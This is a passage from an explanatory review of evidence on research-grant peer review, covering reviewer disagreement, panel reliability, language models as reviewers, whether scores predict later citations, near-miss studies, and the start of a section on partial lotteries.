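A proposal was "sometimes funded" if its best and worst ranks fell on either side of the line, even if it crossed only rarely. That last figure is therefore not the share of winners that a second panel would replace, and in this respect it overstates the effect of chance.

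In other respects, resampling understates how often a second panel would choose different winners. Every resampled panel used scores from the same people, so if the original members liked a proposal unusually well, their high scores carried over to every resampled panel. The members also scored each proposal after hearing two assigned spokespeople discuss it. In one panel, every member gave the same score to each of six proposals. Resampling cannot change a unanimous score, so all six counted as certain winners, but different members might have been unanimous about other proposals. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to disagree more than the resampled ones did, and they proposed an experiment to test this.

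They also tried panels of different sizes. Larger panels left fewer proposals in the uncertain group. Each additional proposal that an 11-member panel placed clearly on one side of the line added about A$18,500 in costs, or 3% of the average grant. They suggested a random draw for proposals that panels could not separate. At the time, they knew of no research funder that had used one.

### Agreement within panels but not between them

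The mock NIH review described earlier had four panels, so its organisers could test how discussion affects scores. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before the meetings. After discussion, it averaged 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between the panels' final scores, slightly worse than chance.

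One application received a final score of 20 from the first panel, 29 from the second and 50 from the third, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, while the fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss. Only two of the 25 applications were discussed by all four panels. Pier and colleagues also videotaped the meetings and saw how scores converged. In one case, all three assigned reviewers had settled on a 4, but changed to a 5 after the chair remarked that their concerns sounded serious for such a good score.

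Discussion can raise agreement within a panel without making the result more repeatable, because it gives the members a shared error. Suppose that the true quality of applications has a variance of 1. Each panel's view of an application is also swayed by influences specific to that panel, such as an enthusiastic expert or a persuasive critic, and the resulting shared errors also have a variance of 1. After discussion, the remaining differences between members of the same panel have a variance of only 0.2.

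The ICC calculated from this panel alone would be 2 / 2.2, or 0.91, because the shared errors look like differences in quality. But a second panel would have its own shared errors, and the two panels' average scores would correlate at only about 0.5. Adding members would help much less than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, since the new members would hear the same expert and the same critic.

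Pier and colleagues report that alpha between panels fell from 0.23 before discussion to −0.05 afterwards. Much of that fall comes from comparing different sets of applications, rather than from discussion making the panels agree less. The first figure covers all 25 applications, while the second covers only those that panels discussed, which they had ranked in the top half. For the discussed applications, alpha between panels was already −0.01 before the meetings.

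Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3 after discussion, counting only the assigned reviewers' scores. This suggests some divergence, but the p-value was 0.051, so the increase could be due to chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence that discussion failed to bring the panels together than that it drove them apart. A Finnish study by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), which Pier and colleagues cite, used 65 applications and 30 reviewers randomly divided between two panels, and also found that discussion did not improve reliability.

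### Two committees at a machine learning conference

The largest experiments in which a second panel repeated the selection used conference papers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted about a quarter of them. The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and a second committee would again have changed about half of the accepted papers.

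The bell-curve model also gives roughly half for a reliability of 0.5 and an acceptance rate of 25%. But the experiments used conference papers, so a funder can't assume the same figure applies to its grants. Paper reviewers can check finished results, while grant reviewers have to guess whether a plan will work and whether the applicant can carry it out. A conference can also accept a few more papers if the reviewers like them, which a funder with a fixed budget cannot do. The experiments do show that large groups of experts can disagree this much even about completed work.

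### The Volkswagen Foundation's trial

In 2024, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder that has also used a partial lottery, compared two ways of judging the same 140 proposals for interdisciplinary projects in the humanities and social sciences. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as reviewers*. In one procedure, the 323 applicants, including co-applicants, reviewed one another's proposals. Nearly all of them reviewed four or five, and each proposal received about ten reviews. The foundation removed the highest and lowest scores and ranked the proposals by the average of the rest.

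In the other procedure, the foundation's staff removed about half of the proposals. Two members of an eight-person panel then scored each remaining proposal, and the panel met to discuss the 42 that received at least one A. The foundation had promised to fund the choices of both groups.

The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Random draws would have produced about one match. The two procedures made the same decision on 125 of the 140 proposals (89%), but that rate is high only because both rejected nearly all of them.

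Nine of the applicants' ten choices had survived the staff's shortlisting and eight had reached the panel's discussion, so they were not obviously eccentric. The panel's choices were spread across the applicants' whole ranking. The groups may have differed partly because they valued different things. Butters and colleagues suggest from their interviews that panellists cared more about feasibility and method, and applicants more about the originality of the idea. The trial was therefore not a pure repeat of the panel's selection, and it is too early to know which group chose better projects.

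The researchers also tested how stable the applicants' ranking was, using the same kind of resampling as Graves and colleagues. On average, 5.5 of the ten winners won again. In 500 runs, no proposal won every time, and about three quarters won at least once.

That 5.5 is probably too high an estimate for a fresh set of applicants. Differences between proposals accounted for only 8.9% of the variance in scores, less than half as much as differences in how generous the reviewers were. With ten reviews per proposal, the Spearman–Brown formula therefore gives a mean-score reliability of about 0.49. At a success rate of 7%, the bell-curve model then predicts that two independent groups of applicants would agree on about three winners in ten. This estimate is rough because it ignores the removal of the highest and lowest scores, but it suggests that the applicants might have disagreed with another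 group of applicants about as much as they disagreed with the panel.

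## Why reviewers disagree and what reduces it

Different kinds of reviewer disagreement need different remedies. Hesselberg and colleagues use three categories from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise comes from reviewers who are always harsh or always lenient. If one reviewer marks everything a point lower than her colleagues do, the funder can add the point back. Pattern noise comes from reviewers who are harsh on one kind of proposal, such as a quantitative researcher who marks down every interview study. His average may be normal, so adjusting it would not help. Occasion noise is the difference between the score a reviewer gives an application today and the one she would give it on another day.

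### The Norwegian study

The 2026 study by Hesselberg and colleagues was a registered report, meaning a journal approved the analysis plan before the researchers carried it out. They analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews from the four Norwegian funders, dating from 2013 to 2024. Most of the reviews they dropped had no other review of the same type for the same application to be compared with.

Across all four funders, the average deviation was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers made 15 predictions about what would increase or reduce it. Four were right, four were wrong about the direction, and for the other seven the researchers found no significant effect.

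| Comparison | Difference in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Outside subject experts, compared with other in-depth reviewers | 15% more |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | 13% more |
| Ten years later | 12% less |
| In-depth reviewers, compared with ordinary panel members | 6% less |
| All reviewers of one gender, compared with an even split | 2% less |
| Programmes with more varied grant sizes (by one standard deviation) | 2% less |
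| Reviewers of more varied ages (by one standard deviation) | 1% more |
| More young reviewers, or a larger grant | No significant difference |

Even the largest of these effects is less than a tenth of a point. The result for subject experts surprised the researchers, who had expected experts to agree more. Outside experts also counted as in-depth reviewers, so they disagreed about 10% more than ordinary panel members did.

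The researchers attributed 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, 24.1% to differences between applications, and 17.5% to differences between funders and programmes. The remaining 55.2% was residual, which includes pattern noise and occasion noise. They concluded that most disagreement comes from particular pairings of reviewer and application, and little from reviewers' general habits.

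These percentages are easy to misread because they describe variation in the size of disagreement, not variation in scores. A reviewer who is always half a point harsh will sometimes be further from the mean than her colleagues and sometimes closer, so her harshness barely affects the percentages. If scores followed a bell curve and differences in harshness made up a fifth of the variance among reviewers of the same application, reviewers would still account for only about 2–4% of the variation in disagreement.

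The 24.1% figure for applications has a similar problem. Two reviewers are always equally far from their own mean, so any disagreement between them looks like a property of the application, even if it is due to chance. With three reviewers, applications would account for about 22% of the variation by chance alone. The figure is therefore weak evidence that some applications are more ambiguous than others.

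A more direct test supports the researchers' conclusion about reviewers' habits of leniency and strictness. When they adjusted the scores to remove all leniency and strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. It would have fallen by about 10% if these habits had made up a fifth of the variance among reviewers of the same application.

How harshly or leniently reviewers score may matter more at other funders. In a comment piece for *Research Professional News*, Marco Seeber of the University of Agder writes that reviewers' biases, including a tendency to score high or low, seem to influence decisions more than differences between proposals do. Biases had the larger influence in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, perhaps because the applicants who served as reviewers each read only a few proposals and had little chance to learn what a typical one looked like.

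The Norwegian study has other limits. When the researchers left out the Kavli Trust, which had twelve reviewers, the share of variation due to differences between funders fell from 17.0% to 0.5%. Nearly all the comparisons between fields come from the Research Council of Norway. The funders also matched reviewers to applications, so subject experts may have disagreed more because they received the most complex applications.

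### Experts and experienced reviewers

Earlier studies also give little reason to think that specialists agree more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, each scored by two reviewers who also rated their own expertise on its topic. Reviewers with more expertise gave harsher scores. The predicted gap between the most and least expert reviewers in the sample was 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 5, almost as large as the standard deviation of all the scores (0.98).

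Pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no more closely than pairs with less. Among the weaker 85% of applications, their scores differed by 1.09 points on average, compared with 0.95 for pairs with less expertise. Among the top 15% of applications by average score, both reviewers scored the application above the study's hypothetical funding line only about a third of the time, whatever their expertise. But nearly all the reviewers knew the topic fairly well, so the study can't show how specialists compare with outsiders.

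Gallo and colleagues discuss two other studies that help explain this. In an experiment that hid applicants' names, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) also found that reviewers who worked closer to an application's topic were harsher, and suggested that specialists notice more weaknesses. But Li (2015) found that NIH panels were more likely to fund applicants whose work their members had cited. Both can be true because a specialist may find more flaws in a plan but also trust a researcher whose work she knows. Li's analysis suggested that this knowledge made funding decisions reflect quality more closely, which is a reason to keep specialists even if they disagree. The risk is that one application gets two specialists while a competing application gets none.

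Experience with a particular scheme may help more than knowledge of the subject. In *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?* (2021), Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues studied more than 50,000 applications to two European schemes, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions and COST Actions, and found less disagreement among reviewers who had worked on earlier calls of the same scheme. The Norwegian study found that being young had no effect, but age is a poor measure of reviewing experience, which its data did not record.

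### How reviewers weigh strengths and weaknesses

Pattern noise can arise when reviewers who agree about an application's merits weigh them differently. Suppose two reviewers on NIH's scale both consider an application highly original (a 2) but hard to carry out (a 6). If the first gives originality 70% of the weight and the second gives it 30%, their overall scores will be 3.2 and 4.8.

Reviewers have different priorities. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, interviewed 65 reviewers for French hospital research grants. Of the 34 who considered some criteria especially important, 12 put originality first, 10 methodology, 5 scientific interest and 4 feasibility. Another 12 reviewers said that every criterion was important. Reviewers also worked differently. Most outside reviewers searched the literature while assessing a proposal, but most of the committee's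 own reviewers did so only to check an opinion they had already formed.

Reviewers seem to differ most over how heavily to penalise risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, analysed the first round of the simulation described earlier. Most reviewers gave the risky proposal a worse score than the flawless one: 65% did so when the risk came from the investigator, 79% when it came from the approach, and 88% when it came from both. But they disagreed about how much worse the score should be. Risk also reduced the weight reviewers gave to innovation.

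Gallo and Schmaling tested whether differences in reviewers' risk tolerance help explain their disagreement. They used a personality questionnaire on openness to experience as a stand-in for risk tolerance and found that it did not predict overall scores. The questionnaire may have been a poor measure of how people judge research risks, but the result gives funders no reason to think they could reduce disagreement by selecting reviewers for their temperament.

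### Feedback, training and clearer criteria

If some reviewers are harsher than others, a simple remedy to try is telling them so. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 42 reviewers at Norway's Dam Foundation (*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, 2021). Each reviewer in one group received two short reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's, one just before the 2018 review period and one near its end. The other group received a single report with general information about the previous round.

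The individual reports made no clear difference. Between 2017 and 2018, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points on a ten-point scale in the group that received individual reports, and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other group. In both groups, only about half of the pairs of scores were within a point of each other. The trial was small, and reviewers had finished 70% of their work on average when the second report arrived. Still, one would expect this result if harshness and leniency cause little of the disagreement.

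Agreement improved at the foundation that year. The reliability of the average of three reviews rose from 0.33 to 0.43 across all proposals. But every reviewer in the trial had received some kind of feedback, so the researchers could not tell whether the reports helped or the reviewers had just become more experienced.

A recent Cochrane review (a systematic review of health evidence) found only ten controlled trials of training for grant or journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method worked. Hesselberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Sattler and colleagues (2015) in which an 11-minute training video raised the ICC to 0.89, compared with 0.61 for people who received only written information. Participants read statements that matched particular points on a rating scale and chose the right score for each, but they did not review proposals. The video taught them how to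 use the scale, which was a weakness of the reviewers in the mock NIH review, but the experiment did not test whether it would help them agree about a real application.

Many researchers recommend clearer criteria. Abdoul and colleagues suggest that funders define each criterion in the same way, and Hesselberg and colleagues, in their 2026 study, suggest adding examples of what each score means. Given the results on risk, such examples might show how many points to take off when a project depends on one uncertain experiment. Neither group tested its proposal. A longer form may also change little if reviewers decide first and fill it in afterwards, as most of the outside reviewers interviewed by Abdoul and colleagues did with their checklists.

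### More reviewers

Adding reviewers is the most dependable remedy, because averaging their scores reduces any noise they do not share. It also takes a lot of work, since the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviews per application to reach a reliability of 0.75.

If a funder with 100 applications raised the number of reviewers per application from 4 to 14, it would need 1,000 more reviews. In the French interviews, the committee's own reviewers usually spent one or two hours on an application, while outside reviewers spent from a few hours to several days. The extra reviews would take 2,000 hours at two hours each, which is more than a year of full-time work, or 10,000 hours at ten hours each.

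Extra reviews take up little of a funder's budget. During the feedback trial, the Dam Foundation paid 220 Norwegian kroner per review, so 1,000 reviews would have cost it less than a third of an average grant. Finding people to write them is harder. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report being told that reviewers turn down nine out of ten requests from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder in Britain. At that rate, 1,000 extra reviews would take about 10,000 invitations.

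A funder can save time by adding reviewers only where they might change the decision. In 2017 and 2018, the Dam Foundation had three people review every eligible proposal. It funded 12% of proposals straight away, rejected 62%, and sent the other 25% to three new reviewers. Proposals closest to the funding line therefore got six reviews, while the average was fewer than four. A good proposal can still be eliminated by bad luck in the first round.

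### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can produce extra reviews almost for free, and researchers have begun to test whether their scores are informative. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human reviewers on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. All six were small or medium-sized models that could run offline, which kept the applications confidential. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose score for each application was the average of ten runs with differently worded instructions.

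The table compares its scores with people's using rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. It also includes the study by Sandström and Thelwall, who gave 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 to several models.

| Applications | Human judges | Model with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, 2023 | Individual outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
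| British, 2023 (shortlisted only) | Individual panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Swedish, 1994 | Expert panels | 0.33 (best result) | 0.62 |

In the British study, the model was only slightly worse than an outside reviewer at predicting another outside reviewer's ranking. If reviewers' errors are independent, each reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of very many reviewers, and the model's at about 0.38. By the same reasoning, adding the model to three human reviewers would improve the ranking about half as much as adding a fourth human. That may be worthwhile because the model costs so little, but a single reviewer is a low standard for comparison. Given two applications, the model picked the one reviewers preferred only 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

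The gap is larger for panel members partly because they saw the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more with each other. The model saw only the sections on the project's aims and methods. The Swedish comparison is also rough, because the 0.62 comes from just 26 applications that two panels scored.

Sandström and Thelwall found that the models did about as well with an application's title and summary as with the full text. They concluded that the scores were guesses based on patterns rather than real evaluations. A model may have learned which topics and methods reviewers tend to like without being able to predict whether a particular study would work. Applicants could also learn to write for the model. Much more capable models now exist, and the two studies don't show how well they would do.

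At least one funder already uses language models to screen applications. The La Caixa Foundation in Spain uses them to pick out the weakest biomedical proposals, which two experts then read quickly. The foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak. According to Sandström and Thelwall, this has slightly reduced the number of reviews it needs.

Another approach is to have a model draft the review. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that checks an application against 228 separate points, cites the evidence for each judgement and leaves an expert to correct the result. Its developers argue that agreement with human scores is not enough, because a plausible score can rest on an arithmetic error or on evidence for the wrong criterion. But if every reviewer starts from the same draft, their scores will probably move closer together even where the draft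 is wrong, as panel members' scores do after a discussion.

### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think funders should not try to remove disagreement. Bailar (1991), whom Hesselberg and colleagues quote, argued that funders do and should choose reviewers for their "different, complementary expertise". If a doctor gives a proposed drug trial a 2 on NIH's scale because patients badly need the treatment, and a statistician gives it a 7 because the trial is too small to detect any benefit, the funder learns more than it would from two doctors who both gave it a 2.

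This argument works only if the funder uses what each reviewer knows. The average of 2 and 7 is 4.5, and the funder can't see from that number either the need for the treatment or the flaw in the trial. The funder has to read the comments and decide whether the applicants could fix the flaw by recruiting more patients.

The mix of reviewers has to be similar for every application. If two doctors review a drug trial that is too small, it may win funding because neither notices the problem, while an equally small trial may be rejected because one of its reviewers specializes in methods. Hesselberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a process is unreliable if a plausible change of reviewers would probably reverse its decisions, even when each reviewer had good reasons for their score. A funder can reduce this risk by giving every application one reviewer for methods and another for the subject.

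Differences in what reviewers know can't justify occasion noise, because a reviewer who changes her score after two weeks has usually learned nothing new about the application. Those differences also don't easily explain why people who read the same short summary, with strengths and weaknesses already listed, scored it so differently.

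## Whether scores predict later work and what a near miss costs

Even if any two sets of reviewers gave an application the same score, a funder would still need to know whether applicants with better scores go on to do better work. Low reliability limits how well scores can predict that work, and so does luck in the outcome: a good paper may go unnoticed because a similar one came out a month earlier. Classical test theory combines the two problems:

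observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the quality that reviewers are trying to judge has a correlation of 0.6 with the quality of later work. If the scores have a reliability of 0.6, about the NIH figure for three reviews, and citations have a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of the work, the observed correlation would be only 0.33. If researchers can follow only the top fifth of applications, the narrower range of scores would lower the correlation to about 0.16, assuming scores are normally distributed. Scores would then account for less than 3% of the variation in outcomes, even though the quality reviewers were trying to judge predicts later work fairly well.

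Researchers can usually follow only the funded applications, because a project without money often never happens. When rejected applicants do carry on, comparing them with the winners mixes up how well the reviewers chose with how much the money helped. The money may help less than one would expect. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, estimated that an NIH research grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication, a 7% increase over five years according to an earlier version of the paper. An NIH postdoctoral fellowship also added about one publication, a 20% increase. They suggest that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, so their estimate is for the effect of losing an NIH grant, not of having no funding at all.

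Citations, the usual measure of later work, also depend on the field and on how long a paper has been available. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, add that scientists often say their most cited work is not their best.

### The dispute over NIH scores

The best-known evidence that NIH scores predict later work comes from Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes for students in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. For each grant, they counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. All the applicants had won grants, so differences between them could not come from whether they were funded.

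A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) went with 15% fewer publications and 19% fewer citations. Publication and citation rates vary by field, and older grants have had longer to collect citations, so Li and Agha compared only grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. The differences were then 9% and 20%. Accounting for each applicant's earlier publications and citations reduced them to 7% and 15%. Adding the applicant's degrees, experience, past NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity made almost no further difference, so the panels had apparently seen something in the applications that a CV would not have shown.

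The differences were larger for the most influential work. Grants with a score one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations and 14% fewer patents. But grants with better scores did not produce fewer papers at the bottom of the citation ranking.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores that would no longer win funding. They reanalysed the grants scored at the 20th percentile or better, about three quarters of the total.

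| | Li and Agha | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 137,215 | 102,740 |
| Scores included | All funded grants | 20th percentile or better |
| Publications | 7% fewer for a score 10 points worse | 0.13 fewer for each point |
| Citations | 15% fewer for a score 10 points worse | 9.6 fewer for each point |
| Variation that scores explain | Not given | About 1% |

Fang and colleagues also considered a case in which NIH funded only half of these grants, choosing them by percentile. A grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of being picked, compared with 50% in a random draw. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, zero, 17% produced no citations.

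These results are more compatible than the two papers' conclusions suggest. At 9.6 citations per point, a score ten points worse would go with 96 fewer citations, about a third of the full-sample average of 291. That slope is steeper than the one Li and Agha reported. But citations vary widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574. If grants were spread evenly over the top 20 percentiles, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which corresponds to about 55 citations. Because 55 is about a tenth of 574, the correlation would be about 0.1, and scores would explain about 1% of the variance in citations.

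Whether 1% matters depends on how many grants a funder makes. On Li and Agha's more cautious estimate, a score ten points worse is associated with about 43 fewer citations. If a funder compared 100 grants with 100 others whose scores were ten points worse, the better-scored group would collect more citations about 70% of the time. With 1,000 grants in each group, the figure would be about 95%. NIH funds thousands of R01s a year, so on average it gains from following the scores, but an applicant who narrowly misses the funding line can reasonably call it bad luck.

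The remaining disagreement is about the range from the 3rd to the 20th percentile. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than the rest, and that among grants with worse scores, no percentile differed significantly from the next. The second finding is only weak evidence that scores in this range don't predict citations. With about 4,900 grants at each percentile, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 citations between neighbouring percentiles, so a steady decline of 9.6 citations per percentile point would usually go undetected.

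Li and Agha also found that scores were most predictive among the best-scored grants. Grants near percentile zero produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, enough to double the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. This seems to conflict with the evidence that reviewers are poor at telling good applications from very good ones. Both could be true if a few applications are so strong that almost any panel would recognise them, while the rest of the top fifth are hard to separate.

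Fang and colleagues suspect that some of the correlation is spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH's funding lines became stricter, so newer grants would tend to have both better scores and more citations. This could affect their slope, which they couldn't adjust for award year, but it can't explain the correlation in Li and Agha's comparisons within a single year.

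The pattern did not hold for the grants with percentiles worse than 50, which made up about 1% of the total. Among these, worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff must have made an exception to fund them. Staff may choose well when they overrule reviewers this rarely, but the result is weak evidence of how well they would choose with the wider discretion that NIH has given them since January 2026.

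### Disagreement as a sign of promise

Some researchers have proposed that funders consider both the average score and how much reviewers disagree. A bold project may appeal strongly to one expert and seem hopeless to another, so disagreement might be a sign of work with a small chance of a major result.

Barnett and colleagues tested whether reviewers' scores and disagreement predicted citations for 227 applications that won funding through the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006, out of 2,063 submitted. A median of ten reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5. After adjustment for year of publication, the expected number of citations for applications with the best mean scores was about twice the average. Neither the standard deviation of the scores nor the gap between the highest and lowest was associated with citations. Citations should also have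 varied more widely among the applications that divided reviewers if those projects were riskier, but they did not.

The study included only funded applications, so it could test only one kind of disagreement. When reviewers of these applications were far apart, usually one had given a poor score and the others had liked the proposal. An application with one enthusiast and several doubters would have had too poor an average to be funded, so the study can't show what happens to such projects, which are the ones a funder looking for neglected ideas would most want to know about. The sample was also small, and a third of the grants had no citations. The study is still a reason not to treat a split panel as a good sign in itself.

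### Picking people

Fellowship selectors try to predict a career, which might be easier than predicting the results of one project. The Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds (BIF) supports young biomedical researchers. Bornmann and Daniel (2005), in *Committee peer review at an international research foundation*, analyzed publications and citations and concluded that BIF's committee did select the best junior scientists for its postgraduate fellowships. In its own summary, *Studies on BIF*, the foundation reports a sample of 2,697 applications from 1985 to 2000 and calls the selection "highly valid".

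That is encouraging, but fellows may later publish better work than rejected applicants because the committee chose well or because the fellowship gave them money, time and a line on a CV. Comparing only what applicants had published before they applied would remove the effect of the fellowship, but it would test whether the committee had recognised people who were already doing well, which is easier than spotting promise.

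NIH supported 1,487 F32 postdoctoral fellowships in 2008. A 2018 digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) reports research concluding that these fellowships increased the number of scientists who carry out NIH-funded research. That is evidence that the fellowships work, but they could have had this effect even if NIH had picked the fellows badly. The evidence on selection comes from cases where NIH staff departed from the reviewers' ranking. For these fellowships, the reviewers' recommendations predicted a later independent research career more closely than the staff's discretion did. So the success of NIH's rare exceptions to the ranking of R01 grants may not carry over to the choice of fellows.

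Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, give a less favourable picture of selection among finalists. They followed people who applied to the UK's Medical Research Council for early-career awards between 2006 and 2016, focusing on 814 applicants who reached the last stage, of whom 408 won. They weighted the applicants statistically so that winners and losers matched on age, past funding, publications, citations and other characteristics, then compared their later careers.

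Winners later brought in much more research income, but overall they did not publish more or get cited more. If the final board had seen promise that the applicants' records did not show, the winners should have done better even if the money had no effect. Citations may be too crude to show a difference, and the award may have helped in ways the study did not measure, such as keeping people in research. Stavropoulou and Viney probably overstate the income gap, because they left out 45 losers who had won an early-career award from another funder.

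Women who won received more citations than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. In interviews, women emphasised the protected time the awards gave them, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave during the award. The finding needs to be replicated, because the difference between the women's result and the men's is only borderline statistically significant.

### Just above and just below the line

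Researchers often use a method called regression discontinuity to separate the effect of winning from the quality of the winner. They compare the few applicants who scored just above the funding line with the few who scored just below it. Because reviewers disagree, an applicant's exact rank depends partly on who reviewed them, so the two groups should be about equally able. The researchers check this by comparing the groups' records before the decision. If the groups' later records differ, and those of neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the ranking do not, winning is the likely cause.

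Many funders do not follow the line strictly. If staff rescue the near losers who impress them most, the people who actually won and lost are no longer alike. The remedy is to compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, whatever decision they received, and to adjust for how much the line changed the chance of funding:

effect of a grant = difference in the outcome / difference in the share funded

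If 80% of applicants just above the funding line and 10% of those just below it received grants, the two groups' grant rates differ by 0.7. If their later success rates differ by 7 percentage points, the estimated effect of a grant is 7 / 0.7, or 10 percentage points.

The Dutch research council uses a strict funding cutoff. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, named for the tendency of success to bring more success, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the council's Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the winners, 26% later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in grants, excluding the Veni itself. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the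 losers.

Publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) showed no jump at the funding cutoff, so winning did not noticeably improve the winners' research. Part of the funding gap arose because fewer near losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of near winners. Most of those who didn't apply had not left academia or the country. If near losers had applied as often as near winners, with no change in their success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest arose because near winners who applied succeeded more often, at 44% compared with 25%. Bol and colleagues think that the earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or that the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

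Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used NIH data to compare 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. They found no difference between the groups on 11 characteristics before the decision. They estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. But the scientists who narrowly missed and stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

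Wang and colleagues argue that failure made the near losers who stayed stronger. The obvious alternative is that failure drove out the weaker scientists. To test this, they removed the winners with the poorest later records until the same share of each group remained. The near losers still outperformed the remaining winners, so they concluded that the loss of weaker scientists could not explain the whole difference.

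An invented example shows how the test can fail. In it, 100 near winners and 100 near losers do equally good later work on average. Seventy winners stay in the system regardless of the quality of their work, but only the 60 most successful losers stay. Removing the ten weakest remaining winners leaves 60 people in each group. If quality follows a bell curve, these winners would average 0.26 standard deviations above the mean of the original 100, and the losers 0.64. The losers would look stronger even though rejection had improved nobody's work, because the test removed only the bottom seventh of a random group of winners, whereas dropping out had already removed the bottom 40% of all the losers.

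Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, think that something like this happened. They repeated both the Dutch and the NIH analyses on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Among people near the line who applied again, the earlier losers had indeed received more citations in the meantime. But the difference disappeared when the researchers added the people near the line who had not reapplied. In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one referee pointed out that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to account for the whole effect.

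This does not fully refute the NIH result. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted scientists as active if they were still publishing, even if they had stopped applying to NIH. But their regression discontinuity estimates were only just significant (p = 0.041 and 0.046). A funder would be unwise to assume that rejection helps good applicants.

The evidence for an advantage of winning was stronger, but the advantage was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of early winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of early losers. Traag and colleagues estimate a probability of about 91% that winners had any advantage. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, an announcement from the institute that ran the study, overstates the result by describing the effect as present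 across all funders. At the Austrian fund, 16% of all early winners later won again, compared with 23% of early losers.

Funders' rules may explain some of these differences. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, for instance, gives bridge grants to strong applicants who miss out, and near losers there did no worse later than near winners. The cause of the advantage also seems to differ. Across the six funders, a typical early winner had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for a similar loser, but earlier success did not raise later review scores. Bol and colleagues suggested that funders consider hiding past awards from reviewers. Hiding them might help in the Netherlands, but would probably do little where the main problem is that near losers don't apply again. Both groups of researchers also recommend telling people who narrowly missed how close they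 came.

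## How partial lotteries select, and the Swiss method

In a partial lottery, the funder draws lots among some of the applications that reviewers have judged. These lotteries differ in which applications enter the draw and what chance each has of winning, and both choices affect how good the winners are likely to be.

### The threshold lottery

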